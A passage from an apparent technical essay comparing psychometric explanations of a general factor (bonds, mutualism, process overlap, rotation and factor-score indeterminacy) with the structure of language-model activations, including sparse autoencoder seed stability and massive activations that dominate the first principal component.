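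Whether a bond is a piece of general ability depends on what "general" means. Any bond could have been used by any test, but most are used by only some. Improving one bond raises scores only on the tests that use it, whereas improving g raises scores on all the tests in proportion to their loadings. The two models therefore imply the same correlations but different effects of changing a single element. Thomson made a related point in 1949, when he replied to people who took the bond model to mean only that g is composite. He insisted that its causes form an "inextricable tangle".

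Another objection is that the elements' independence doesn't matter. A pile of rocks has a real total weight even though the weights of the individual rocks are unrelated.

The algebra of the bonds model supports this objection. Let T be the sum of all N elements in a person. Its variance is N, and its covariance with test i is the number of elements the test uses, Npᵢ. The correlation between T and the test is then Npᵢ/√(N × Npᵢ), or √pᵢ, which is the test's loading. The product of two tests' correlations with T is √(pᵢpⱼ), which equals their expected correlation, so the tests have no expected correlation once T is held fixed. Within the model, the total therefore has all the statistical properties of Spearman's g. *Measuring mental capacity* also proposes to estimate a person's mental capacity from test scores, and describes this capacity as analogous but not equivalent to g.

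The total is real, but whether it is a unitary mechanism, in the sense defined earlier, depends on what responds to it. A truck's springs respond to the total weight of the rocks it carries, whichever rocks they are. Weight is a unitary mechanism for the truck because every rock affects the springs only through that total. No test in the bonds model responds to T this way. If a person gained strength in elements that a test doesn't use and lost as much in elements that it does use, T would stay the same but the score would fall.

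A quantity like T is an index. Kovacs and Conway (2019) propose interpreting IQ as an index too, a formative summary of specific abilities that does not reflect an underlying general ability. *g, a Statistical Myth* describes a hypothetical score that combines IQ, physical fitness and good looks. It suggests that this score would probably predict success in life better than IQ alone, but that nobody would take it for a cause.

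Showing that a factor is heritable does not establish that it reflects a single cause. Suppose genes account for half the variance of every element and the elements remain independent. Genes then account for half the variance of any sum of elements, and for nearly half the variance of test scores that add a little noise to such sums. A factor computed from those scores will look heritable too. Shalizi makes the same point by adding height, whose heritability is about 0.8 in developed countries, to blood triglyceride level, whose heritability is about 0.5, which gives a heritable but meaningless quantity.

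Evidence about particular tests and brain injuries could count against the bonds model more directly. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* reviews three criticisms by the psychologists Jensen and Eysenck:

- Some very narrow tests have high loadings on g. In the simplest bonds model, a test with a loading of 0.8 must use 64 percent of all the elements, which is hard to believe of a narrow task.
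- Some tests that look unrelated correlate highly, while repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards often correlate only modestly.
- Brain damage sometimes causes very specific impairments, where the model would lead one to expect general ones.

The review doubts that the findings behind these criticisms are robust. If they are, they are evidence against a model that draws elements at random, but a model with a less random draw could still be consistent with them.

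Such a version is necessary anyway, because real test batteries need more than one factor and the original model produces only one. Shalizi, and separately Bartholomew and colleagues, proposed drawing elements from several pools. With r pools, the correlations match those of a model with r factors. This reproduces the data but does not identify what the pools are.

### Abilities that help each other grow

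The positive manifold can also arise without any overlap between tests. Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed in 2006 that abilities begin independent and become correlated because they help each other develop. A larger vocabulary, for example, makes it easier to reason about new subjects, and reasoning helps a child work out what new words mean. The model, called mutualism, borrows its equation from ecology:

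dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ/Kᵢ

Here xᵢ is the current level of ability i, aᵢ is its growth rate, and Kᵢ is the limit it would reach on its own. This limit depends on genes and environment. Mᵢⱼ is how strongly ability j promotes the growth of ability i. The limits are uncorrelated across people, so no single source produces the individual differences.

Growth stops when the right-hand side is zero. Dividing by aᵢxᵢ and rearranging gives

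xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ

so each ability ends at its own limit plus the help it receives. Take four abilities that all help each other with strength 0.2 and whose limits vary equally. Solving the four equations shows that the first ability ends up proportional to 3K₁ + K₂ + K₃ + K₄, and the others follow the same pattern. On this scale, each ability has variance 9 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 12, and any two have covariance 3 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 8. All the correlations are therefore 8/12, or 0.67. PC1 explains 75 percent of the variance, and a single common factor with loadings of 0.82 reproduces the correlations exactly.

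The example illustrates a general result in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, that mutualism with equal interactions implies the same covariance matrix as a one-factor model with equal loadings. A few weak, unequal interactions can also produce positive correlations, even if some are negative. It matters that weak interactions can be enough, because training in one ability often carries over only weakly to others.

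Critics have argued that if abilities become correlated by strengthening each other, they should correlate less in young children than in adults, but that g appears stable from age three. Van der Maas and Kan dispute the premise of this argument. The model also predicts, unlike the bonds model, that raising K₁ early in life eventually raises all four abilities, though the first rises three times as much as each of the others. By contrast, an intervention on g would raise abilities equally if their loadings were equal.

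Mutualism explains differences between people who have each developed separately. The nearest equivalent for language models would be a table whose rows are models, such as Krakauer's, because skills might strengthen each other as each model trains. Mutualism is less useful for explaining a PC1 over prompts, which comes from a single trained network.

### Tests that share an executive bottleneck

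Process overlap theory, which Kovacs and Conway introduced in 2016, keeps Thomson's idea that tests share processes but drops his assumption that each test samples them at random. Tests draw on executive processes, such as keeping a goal in mind or ignoring distractions, and on domain-specific ones, such as verbal or spatial processes. In the summary by Burgoyne and colleagues (2022), the correlations are all positive because all tests draw on the same pool of executive processes, and similar tests cluster because only tests of the same ability draw on the same specific processes.

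As a simplified example, suppose every test uses 60 of 100 executive processes and 40 of the 50 processes in its own domain, and all the processes are independent. Two tests from different domains are expected to share 60 × 60/100, or 36 processes, so they correlate at 0.36. Two tests from the same domain also share 40 × 40/50, or 32 domain-specific processes, which raises their correlation to 0.68. This pattern of correlations looks like a general factor with group factors beneath it.

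The actual theory isn't a simple count. Conway and colleagues write the probability of solving an item as a product over the domains the item requires:

P = ∏ₗ 1/(1 + e^(−zₗ))

where zₗ adds up how far the person's abilities in domain l exceed what the item demands. Strength in one spatial process can compensate for weakness in another, because both enter the same zₗ. It can't compensate for weakness in another domain. If a person has a 0.9 chance of meeting an item's verbal demands and a 0.5 chance of meeting its executive demands, the chance of solving it is 0.45, and perfect verbal ability would raise that only to 0.5. Executive processes therefore act as a bottleneck for very different tasks.

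Kovacs and Conway report in a conference abstract that data simulated from the theory fit a model with a general factor at the top, although the simulation contained no single general ability.

Process overlap theory handles clusters of tests better than Thomson's model does, but its central claim requires several distinct executive processes. If all executive processing relied on one capacity for controlling attention, the bottleneck would be a general ability, and the theory would not differ from g. Conway and colleagues acknowledge that the original theory treated the executive system as a black box, and that researchers still disagree about its parts. One influential group treats attentional control as a single broad ability, and another divides executive function into three factors.

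### The same algebra in activations

For a language model, the elements are features and the measured variables are the entries of an activation. Suppose an activation is a sum of N features,

h = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + f_N v_N

where vᵢ is a unit vector, the direction of feature i, and fᵢ is how active the feature is, centred and with variance one. A dominant component can arise because the features tend to be active together, or because their directions overlap.

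In the first case, the features tend to be active together. Their directions are at right angles, and the activities of any two features correlate at c. With the feature directions as axes, the covariance matrix is the same as for equally correlated tests, so PC1 again weights every feature equally and has variance 1 + (N − 1)c. The other N − 1 components each have variance 1 − c.

Now let the features be active independently, but let any two directions have a cosine of c. The covariance matrix is C = Σᵢvᵢvᵢᵀ. Let s be the sum of all the directions. Its inner product with any vᵢ is 1 + (N − 1)c, which is one for vᵢ itself and c for each of the others. So

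Cs = Σᵢ vᵢ(vᵢᵀs) = [1 + (N − 1)c] s

and s points along a component with the same variance as before. For the difference between any two directions, the same calculation gives C(vᵢ − vⱼ) = (1 − c)(vᵢ − vⱼ), so the other N − 1 components have variance 1 − c here too.

With 100 features and c = 0.2, PC1 has a variance of 20.8 out of a total of 100 in both cases. Every other component has a variance of 0.8, so PC1's variance is 26 times as large as the next one's. A single variable can produce the same figures if it contributes a variance of 20 along one direction and unrelated variation contributes 0.8 in each of the 100 dimensions.

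| What the network contains | PC1's variance share | Cosine of a feature's direction with PC1 | Correlation of a feature's activity with the projection on PC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 features at right angles, activity correlated at 0.2 | 20.8% | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| 100 independent features, directions with cosine 0.2 | 20.8% | 0.46 | 0.10 |
| One variable plus unrelated variation | 20.8% | 1.00 | 0.98 |

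The last row of the table gives the figures for the single variable. The cosine and the correlation swap values between the first two rows. When the features are at right angles, PC1 is their sum divided by √100, so its cosine with each is 0.1. The projection on PC1 is the sum of the activities divided by 10. It has a covariance of 2.08 with each feature's activity and a standard deviation of √20.8, or 4.56, so the correlation is 0.456. When the directions overlap, their sum s has length √(100 × 20.8), or 45.6, and an inner product of 20.8 with each direction, so the cosine is 0.456. The projection is then 0.456 times the sum of 100 independent activities, and its correlation with each is 0.1.

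The cosine between a known feature and PC1 can mislead a researcher about how closely the two are related. In the first row, every feature has a cosine of only 0.1 with PC1, even though PC1 consists entirely of these features. In the second row, the cosine is substantial, but PC1 barely tracks the feature.

Thomson's model belongs in the second row. Each bond is active independently, and its direction is a list of ones and zeros showing which tests use it. Because the entries are all zero or one, the lists of different bonds overlap, and the sum of many of them dominates the covariance.

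Feature directions can have negative entries, so they don't automatically overlap. If 100 directions were random in a 4,096-dimensional space, their cosines would average zero, with a typical magnitude of 0.016. PC1 would explain about 1.3 percent of the variance, the same as for pure noise in a 100-by-4,096 table. So if overlapping directions produce a large PC1, something must make them point partly the same way.

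Compression may be one cause. When a network stores more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition, features have to share directions. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) notes that changing one feature then disturbs others, and that some features share dimensions because the data are structured that way. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) studied which features end up close together. They trained small networks to compress and then reconstruct lists of which of 10,000 common words appeared in passages of Wikipedia. The words were the features, so the researchers knew exactly which features the data contained and how often any two occurred together.

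Prieto and colleagues found that overlap between features can help a network when the features occur together, although the usual account of superposition treats overlap as interference to minimise. If "December" and "Christmas" have similar directions, the presence of one contributes to reconstructing the other, which is usually correct because the words tend to appear together. Networks used overlap in this way most when they had few dimensions or were trained with weight decay, a common penalty on large weights. Weight decay favours overlap because a network's squared weights must sum to roughly d to keep d features separate and filter out the interference, but only to m if it projects the features onto m shared dimensions. Words with related meanings formed clusters as a result. Language models also contain clusters of related features, and developers commonly train them with weight decay,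 but the experiment used much simpler networks.

If real networks do the same, correlated activity and overlapping directions will often occur together. Their effects multiply. For N features whose activities have pairwise correlation c and whose directions have pairwise cosine d, the variance along PC1 is [1 + (N − 1)c] × [1 + (N − 1)d], and the variance along each other component is (1 − c)(1 − d). With 100 features and both values at 0.2, PC1 has a variance of 433 out of 496, or 87 percent, even though any two features share only 4 percent of the variance in their activity and their directions are 78 degrees apart. With both values at 0.05, PC1 still explains 28 percent, compared with 6 percent when only one of the two effects is present.

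Correlated activity may itself have a single cause. One upstream variable might switch on all 100 features, or the same things might appear together in the prompts. Shalizi describes a human parallel in which verbal, spatial and problem-solving abilities depend on separate genes and parts of the brain. Nutrition, illness and schooling could still make these abilities correlate. Their common factor would then measure the quality of a child's environment and would not correspond to anything inside the child.

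If the activity of every feature were normally distributed, the three networks in the table would produce identical distributions of activations, and no analysis of the activations alone could tell them apart. But many features are inactive on most inputs. When only one of the independent, overlapping features is active, the activation moves along that feature's own direction, at an angle of 63 degrees to PC1. SAEs are designed to find sparse features, so they may be able to separate features that PCA merges. This is harder when features almost always appear together, because few inputs then contain one without the rest.

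## Why the data do not fix the axes

In an earlier example, two unrelated abilities, h and i, produced positive correlations among four tests and a PC1 with 59 percent of the variance. A psychologist could not have identified h and i from the correlations alone, because other pairs of factors reproduce all six correlations exactly. Each column of the table gives a pair that reproduces them, with the four tests' loadings on both factors.

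| | General ability and a contrast | Unrelated abilities h and i | Two abilities correlated at 0.47 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1 | 0.71, 0.42 | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.82, 0 |
| Test 2 | 0.71, 0.28 | 0.7, 0.3 | 0.69, 0.14 |
| Test 3 | 0.71, −0.28 | 0.3, 0.7 | 0.14, 0.69 |
| Test 4 | 0.71, −0.42 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0, 0.82 |

In the first column, every test depends equally on one general ability, and the second factor raises scores on tests 1 and 2 while lowering them on tests 3 and 4. The correlation between tests 1 and 2 is 0.71 × 0.71 + 0.42 × 0.28, or 0.62. Using h and i, the correlation is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3, which is also 0.62.

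### Rotation and the conventions of PCA

Let A be the matrix of loadings, with a row for each test and a column for each factor. If the factors are uncorrelated and have variance one, the correlations between tests are the off-diagonal entries of AAᵀ. A rotation matrix T satisfies TTᵀ = I, so

(AT)(AT)ᵀ = ATTᵀAᵀ = AAᵀ

and the rotated loadings AT fit exactly as well as A. Turning h and i by 45 degrees gives the general ability and the contrast. For test 1, the new loadings are (0.8 + 0.2)/√2 = 0.71 and (0.8 − 0.2)/√2 = 0.42. Rohe and Zeng (2020), in *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference*, trace the formal result to Anderson and Rubin (1956), who showed that all rotations fit equally well when the factors are normally distributed. They also quote Shalizi's reaction to this freedom: "how on Earth can we interpret them?"

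PCA gives a definite answer only because it follows two conventions. Its axes must be at right angles, and each must capture as much of the remaining variance as possible. Applying the same conventions to the variance that the two factors explain selects the first column of the table. The squared loadings on the general ability add up to 2.0, compared with 0.52 for the contrast and 1.26 each for h and i.

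Engelhardt and Stephens (2010), in *Analysis of Population Structure*, compared PCA with sparse factor analysis, which favours loadings near zero, on genetic data from Europeans, Africans and East Asians. The two methods reconstructed the data almost identically but used different axes. Sparse factor analysis gave each group its own factor, while PCA described everyone by the overall average plus contrasts between groups. When the researchers removed half of the Africans from the data, the sparse factors barely changed, but the principal components shifted noticeably, because the average and the contrasts depend on how many people each group contributes.

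### Two equal causes

Suppose a language model represents how formal a prompt is along one direction and how technical it is along a perpendicular direction. Both variables have variance one, and they correlate at 0.6 because technical prompts tend to be formal. Along the diagonal between the two directions, the variance is (1 + 1 + 2 × 0.6)/2 = 1.6, and along the other diagonal it is 0.4. PC1 is therefore the first diagonal, with 80 percent of the variance. Its cosine with each direction is 0.71, so it lies midway between them.

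The projection on PC1 correlates at 0.89 with both formality and technicality. A researcher who had thought of only one of these would find that PC1 tracks it closely and dominates the variance, and might name the component after it. But steering along PC1 would change both variables by equal amounts.

PC1 would point midway between the two directions even if the correlation were only 0.05, but it would then hold just 52.5 percent of the variance, and a researcher could hardly find it in a sample. For normally distributed data with n observations, the typical angle between the estimated and the true PC1, in radians, is about

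√(λ₁λ₂/n) / (λ₁ − λ₂)

where λ₁ and λ₂ are the variances along the two components. With 100 prompts and a correlation of 0.6, this is 0.067 radians, or about 4 degrees. With a correlation of 0.05, the formula gives 57 degrees, which is too large for it to be accurate but shows that the sample leaves the direction almost undetermined. Getting within 4 degrees would take about 22,000 prompts.

Components with similar variances can therefore change a lot between samples. The plane that two such components span may still be stable if the remaining components have much smaller variances, and comparing planes is then more informative than comparing single directions. A dominant component is stable because λ₁ is far larger than λ₂, but its stability is not evidence of a single cause. In the example, samples of a hundred prompts consistently give a direction that lies between two causes.

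### Simple structure and the return of g

Thurstone developed a rule for choosing among rotations, which he called simple structure, in books published in 1935 and 1947. Each test should depend on as few factors as possible, so the best rotation is the one that leaves the most loadings at zero. Rohe and Zeng reproduce his five criteria. Two of them are that every test should have at least one zero loading and that, for any two factors, only a few tests should load on both. Thurstone also plotted the loadings on each pair of factors. When simple structure holds, most points lie near the origin or along two "radial streaks", and the axes should run along the streaks. If the points fill a circle evenly, he wrote, the plot "leaves one unconvinced, no matter where the axes are drawn".

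This rule calls for factors with many zero loadings. Every test loads strongly on g, so the rotation that comes closest to simple structure replaces g with several narrower abilities. In the table, h and i are closer to simple structure than the general ability and the contrast are, but none of their loadings is zero.

Zero loadings require axes that are not at right angles, so the factors must correlate. In the last column of the table, one axis runs along test 1 and the other along test 4, which makes two loadings exactly zero and two more small. The two abilities then correlate at 0.47. Thurstone favoured correlated factors for this reason, and in one worked example he reduced fifteen psychological tests to three correlated abilities.

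Once the abilities correlate, a psychologist can place g above them, as in the hierarchical model. If the two abilities depend on g equally, each has a loading on g of √0.47, or 0.69, and each of the four tests has a loading on g of 0.57. All three sets of axes reproduce the same correlations, but g explains half the variance of each test with the first set, none with the second, and 32 percent with the third.

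### Scores remain uncertain after the axes are fixed

Fixing the axes doesn't determine each person's score on a factor. This is called factor-score indeterminacy, and it arises even in a one-factor model whose loadings are known exactly. According to *Generalized Linear Factor Score Regression*, it exists because there are more unobserved variables than observed ones. For example, four tests give four scores per person, but Spearman's model has five unknowns per person (g and the four specific terms).

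Take the one-factor example with loadings of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. The best estimate of g is a weighted sum of the test scores, ĝ, whose squared correlation with g is

R² = S/(1 + S), where S = Σ wᵢ²/(1 − wᵢ²)

The four terms of S are 4.26, 1.78, 0.96 and 0.56, so S is 7.56 and R² is 0.88. The other 12 percent of g's variance is a part u that doesn't correlate with any test, so that g = ĝ + u. Now reverse the sign of u to get g′ = ĝ − u. This variable also has variance one and has the same correlation with every test as g does, so it satisfies the model equally well. The correlation between g and g′ is

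R² − (1 − R²) = 2R² − 1

or about 0.77. Louis Guttman showed in 1955 that two equally valid sets of scores can correlate as low as this. If R² is below one half, the minimum is negative, and people who score high on one version of the factor may tend to score low on the other.

Johnson (2014), in *Realism and Uncertainty of Unobservable Common Causes in Factor Analysis*, considers four tests with lower loadings, from 0.8 down to 0.4. R² is then about 0.74, and the minimum correlation is 0.48. Johnson points out that the data do not determine even the shape of the distribution. One choice of u makes the distribution of ability symmetrical, while another implies a small group with exceptionally high ability and no matching group at the bottom.

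Real general factors can be less determinate than the four-test example. *The General Factor of Psychopathology (p)* reports models in which p, a proposed general factor behind symptoms of mental disorder, has correlations of 0.83 to 0.89 with its estimated scores. By Guttman's formula, the minimum correlation between two valid sets of p scores is then 0.38 to 0.58. Waller (2023), in *Breaking Our Silence on Factor Score Indeterminacy*, complains that few textbooks mention this problem.

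Some statisticians deny that this indeterminacy is a serious problem. *Intervention and Identifiability in Latent Variable Modelling* follows Bartholomew and Knott, who argue that it disappears once the model includes a full probability distribution for the factor, given enough suitable variables. In the four-test example with normal distributions, a person's g then has mean ĝ and a standard deviation of 0.34. This distribution specifies what the tests reveal about each person's g, but the uncertainty remains. How much that matters depends on what one takes g to be. If g is a real quantity in the brain, it has a true value that the tests measure imperfectly, but if the factor model is all that defines g, there is no fact about which of the competing scores is right.

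More variables reduce the problem, because each one measures g with its own independent error and the errors average out. Ward shows in *Factor Indeterminacy in Generalizability Theory* that with two tests correlated at one third, two valid sets of scores need not correlate at all. When all tests correlate at 0.25, the minimum correlation between two such sets is −0.20 for two tests, 0.54 for ten and 0.94 for a hundred. For 4,096 activation entries it would be above 0.99, if a single factor explained all the correlations between entries. Principal component scores don't have this indeterminacy. As the Personality Project notes, they can be calculated directly from the data, whereas factor scores have to be estimated.

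### What can fix the axes

Rotations are impossible to tell apart only if the factors are normally distributed. If two independent normal variables have equal variance, their scatter plot is a round cloud that looks the same after any rotation. No other independent variables have this property, by Maxwell's theorem, which Rohe and Zeng use to explain why rotation can work. For example, two independent variables that each equal 1 or −1 form the corners of a square, and the corners show the directions of the axes.

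Independent component analysis (ICA) uses this fact to separate mixed signals. It first rescales the data to have a variance of one in every direction, which removes everything PCA could use to pick an axis. It then looks for the rotation that makes the distributions of the projections as far from normal as possible.

One measure of distance from normality is kurtosis, the average fourth power of a centred variable divided by its squared variance. A normal variable has a kurtosis of 3, and the difference from 3 is the excess kurtosis. If two independent sources both have variance one and excess kurtosis k, a projection at angle θ to the first source has excess kurtosis

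k(cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ)

which equals k along either source and k/2 midway between them. Suppose each source is zero on 95 percent of inputs and otherwise takes a positive or negative value of fixed size. Its excess kurtosis is then 17, against 8.5 on the diagonal, so the original axes stand out clearly. For normal sources k is zero, and every angle gives the same answer.

Varimax, a rotation Henry Kaiser introduced in 1958, makes the squared entries in each column as uneven as possible, so that a few are large and most are close to zero. Psychologists used it because the results were easier to interpret. Rohe and Zeng proved that, with enough data, PCA followed by Varimax recovers the true factors if, among other conditions, the factors are independent and have a kurtosis above 3. They also proved that a variable meets the kurtosis condition if it equals zero more than five sixths of the time.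 By preferring zeros, Thurstone was therefore in effect checking whether the data could identify the axes.

Rohe and Zeng also applied the method to 300,000 New York Times articles, with a column for each of about 100,000 words. Plots of the leading components showed radial streaks that were not aligned with the axes, and Varimax rotated the streaks onto the axes. The method needs more data when the factors are close to normal. In the bound given by *Discussion of "Vintage factor analysis with Varimax performs statistical inference"* (2022), halving a small excess kurtosis roughly quadruples the sample size that guarantees success.

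The example of formality and technicality violates the independence assumption, because the two variables correlate at 0.6. ICA returns sources that are uncorrelated in the data, so it can't return these two. Sparsity can still help recover their directions. Suppose each variable is either present or absent, each is present in 10 percent of prompts, and both are present in 6.4 percent, which gives the correlation of 0.6. PC1 still points midway between the two directions, but 3.6 percent of prompts are formal but not technical, and another 3.6 percent are technical but not formal. Each of these prompts differs from the prompts that are neither along only one of the two original directions.

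An SAE limited to two directions could reconstruct every prompt exactly by learning formality and technicality, using an average of 0.2 active directions per prompt. Learning a third direction, PC1, for prompts that are both formal and technical would lower the average to 0.136. Optimizing for sparsity can therefore lead an SAE to represent a common combination as its own feature, even though the network has two separate variables.

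### Whether SAEs recover the same features

Sparsity does not fully fix the axes, because SAEs trained on the same activations learn partly different directions when they start from different random weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) compared SAEs that differed only in the seed, the number that determines those starting weights. They paired each feature in one SAE with a feature in another to make the pairs as similar as possible overall. They counted a feature as shared if it had a cosine of at least 0.7 with its partner, both in the direction that detects the feature and in the direction that writes it back. Two SAEs with about 33,000 features each shared 42 percent of them in Pythia-160M, a small language model, and two with 131,000 features each shared 30 percent in Llama 3 8B.

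Larger dictionaries generally agree less between runs. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), the share of features with a match in a second run fell from 92 percent for SAEs with 512 features to 55 percent for SAEs with 32,768. Agreement also depends on the amount of training data. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on smaller samples with one trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, training on 5 million tokens brought reconstruction close to that of the reference, but only 2 percent of features strictly matched. With 50 million tokens, 29 percent did. The paper also proves that the features should eventually agree, but only on the assumption that all the best solutions contain the same features, which rotation puts in doubt.

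In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, to see which features fail to recur. About 52 percent of features reappeared in at least 95 percent of the other runs, while 10 percent reappeared in at most 5 percent. The unstable features mostly responded to details such as punctuation and fragments of words. Removing them damaged reconstruction and next-token prediction much less than removing stable features, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable ones.

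Although the unstable features differed from run to run, the subspaces they spanned were similar. To see how this could happen, Gerasimov and colleagues built a toy data set with 100 features in 32 dimensions, 80 of them pointing in unrelated directions and 20 lying in a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run, but features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. This is the rotation problem confined to part of the space. Many sets of directions within a plane can rebuild the same points about equally well, so each run found a different set. The researchers don't claim that this explains every unstable feature in real models. More training doesn't remove the instability, since the unstable share levelled off at about 8 percent after 10 billion tokens.

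Even when two features point the same way, they may be active on different inputs. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, compared the effects of removing two matched features, one from each of two SAEs, from an image model. A pair passed if the two changes in the model's output differed by at most half the size of the first change. Between 12 and 70 percent of matched pairs passed, depending on the model, the layer and the size of the SAE. No pairs passed when Li shuffled the matches or when the second SAE had random directions. Some features therefore have similar effects across training runs, but a match in direction isn't enough to establish this.

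In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) tested whether agreement between runs with different seeds indicates that the learned features are correct. They generated artificial activations from known dictionaries so they could compare the learned features with the true ones. The directions a standard SAE learned had an average cosine similarity of 0.98 with the true directions when there were 3,072 equally common features, but only 0.37 when there were 12,288. Across methods and settings, agreement between seeds correlated at 0.90 with recovery of the true directions. Their own method, which optimises the active features separately for each input during training, recovered the true directions almost perfectly in all 16 settings. On four real models, its matched features had an average cosine similarity of 0.84 across seeds, which was higher than for standard SAEs but lower than on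 artificial data.

These results make agreement across seeds useful evidence, but not proof. Different methods can still divide the same region differently. For example, one SAE had a single "beer bottle" feature, while Choi and colleagues' method learned separate directions for bottle necks, bubbles and beer in glasses.

Agreement between SAEs is still a better guide than whether a feature looks interpretable. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, automatic descriptions of the features could still score well, but few features recurred across seeds. In *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Benson, Yang and Reichstein found that SAEs with fixed random directions produced features for satellite data that looked about as specific as those of trained SAEs, but the trained SAEs left one-eighth as much variance unexplained on one of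 the two data sets. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that a dominant PC1 can make SAEs disagree in models where a few activations are extremely large.

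## How very large activations take over the first component

In the middle layers of many language models, PC1 mostly reflects a few numbers that are thousands of times larger than the rest. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) named these numbers "massive activations", using "activation" to mean a single entry of the vector. In a middle layer of LLaMA2-7B, a short text produced about 40,000 entries, of which at most four were massive. The largest was about 2,000, while the median size of all entries was 0.2. The massive activations always appeared in the same two dimensions, and only at the first token and the first full stop or line break.

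### How a network writes them

Each layer of a language model contains an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. Every block adds its output to the token's activation, so a value that one block adds stays until a later block cancels it.

Massive activations usually start in one or two early feed-forward blocks. In most recent models, such a block computes two sets of weighted sums of its input and multiplies them in pairs. If the input grows along some direction, both sums in a pair can grow in proportion, so their product can grow with the square. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Llama 2 7B, the entries that become massive all respond to nearly the same input direction. A token that aligns with this direction gets huge values in all of those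 entries, in nearly fixed ratios.

Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, traced the trigger for massive activations in six models to a single entry of the block's input. In Llama-3.2-1B this is entry 894. In one test sequence it was 8.8 for the first token and at most about 1 for the others, and only the first token developed massive activations. When the researchers fed the block random numbers, massive activations appeared if the largest number was in entry 894, but not if it was in either of two other entries. They dispute an approximation used by Sun, Canziani and colleagues, which roughly held in only one of the six models. Both accounts still describe a squared response to a narrow trigger.

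The first token sets off this response because it has no earlier tokens to draw on. Its attention block therefore applies the same linear map in every prompt, and this map pushes the activation towards the trigger. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that over 98 percent of the vocabulary produced massive activations in the first position, but rarely did so in later positions. Full stops and line breaks can set it off in the same way, because early attention blocks give them little information from other tokens. Middle layers barely change the huge values, and one or a few late blocks cancel them by adding values of the opposite sign.

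### Attention sinks

Each head in an attention block spreads weights over the current and earlier tokens. These weights must sum to one, even when no token is relevant. Trained models often put most of the weight on the first token, which researchers call an attention sink.

Massive activations make attention sinks easy to form. The model rescales each activation vector to a standard length before every block. When a few entries are huge, rescaling shrinks all the others to almost nothing, so tokens with massive activations enter the block as nearly the same vector, whatever the word. Attention heads can learn to use that vector as a fixed default.

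The model needs its massive activations, but they work as constants and don't have to vary from text to text. When Sun, Chen and colleagues set the massive activations in one layer of LLaMA2-7B to zero, average accuracy on five benchmarks fell from 69 to 37 percent. When they instead replaced those activations with their averages over 100 texts, accuracy stayed at 69 percent.

Sinks can exist without massive activations. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained models with an extra rescaling step after each block, which cut the largest value from 3,818 to 520 but left sinks almost as common. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a learned gate inside the attention block that eliminated massive activations but not sinks, and another gate after attention that eliminated the sinks. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (Kim, Shin and Park, 2026) reports that the gate after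 attention cut the attention on the first token from 46.7 to 4.8 percent, and that the production model Qwen3-Next uses it. Newer models may therefore be less affected.

### Why a few tokens dominate the covariance

Suppose a fraction p of tokens have an extra vector of length M, always in the same direction, and all other variation adds up to a variance of V. The coordinate along that direction is M for a fraction p of tokens and zero for the rest, so its variance is p(1 − p)M². Ignoring ordinary variation along the same direction, its share of the total is

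p(1 − p)M² / [p(1 − p)M² + V]

Let V be 1, so that an ordinary activation typically lies at distance 1 from the average. If one token in a hundred has an extra vector of length 50, the direction of that vector accounts for 96 percent of the variance. If the extra vector has length 10, its direction still accounts for half of the variance.

Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, proved a similar result for activations that have not been centred. If the first token's squared length is c times the sum of all the others, the leading direction holds at least c/(c + 1) of the summed squares, because the first token's direction holds at least that much. To test the cause, they used Llama 3 8B, where an artificial start marker precedes every text, and deleted what the first feed-forward block adds to this marker. The marker's activation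 then stayed within twice the length of the others, and the leading direction lost most of its dominance. The share of heads with a sink at the marker fell from at least 85 percent to zero.

### PC1 in ten models

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, a November 2026 paper by Nathan Delisle and Chenhao Tan, measured PC1 in ten open models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. They ran the models on Wikipedia text and centred the activations from a middle layer. PC1's share of the variance ranged from 70 percent in Gemma-2-9B to 99.9 percent in Qwen-2.5-7B.

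They also followed PC1 through all twelve layers of Pythia-160M and compared it with three copies that had random weights.

| Point in Pythia-160M | PC1's share, trained | PC1's share, untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first layer | 5% | 4–5% |
| Layer 0 | 10% | 4–5% |
| Layer 1 | 21% | 4–5% |
| Layer 2 | 59% | 4–5% |
| Layer 3 | 93% | 4–5% |
| Layer 6 | 92% | 4% |
| Layer 9 | 78% | 4–5% |
| Layer 10 | 45% | 4–5% |
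| Layer 11 | 64% | 4% |
| After the final rescaling | 6% | 4% |

In a table of pure noise this size, PC1 would explain about 0.2 percent of the variance, so even the untrained networks preserve some structure from the text. But nearly all of PC1's dominance in the middle layers comes from training.

A simple test of whether massive activations are responsible is to leave out the first token and rerun PCA. The results differ greatly between models.

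| Model | PC1's share, all tokens | PC1's share, without the first token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 97% | 4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B without a start marker | 98% | 91% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96% | 92% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77% | 67% |
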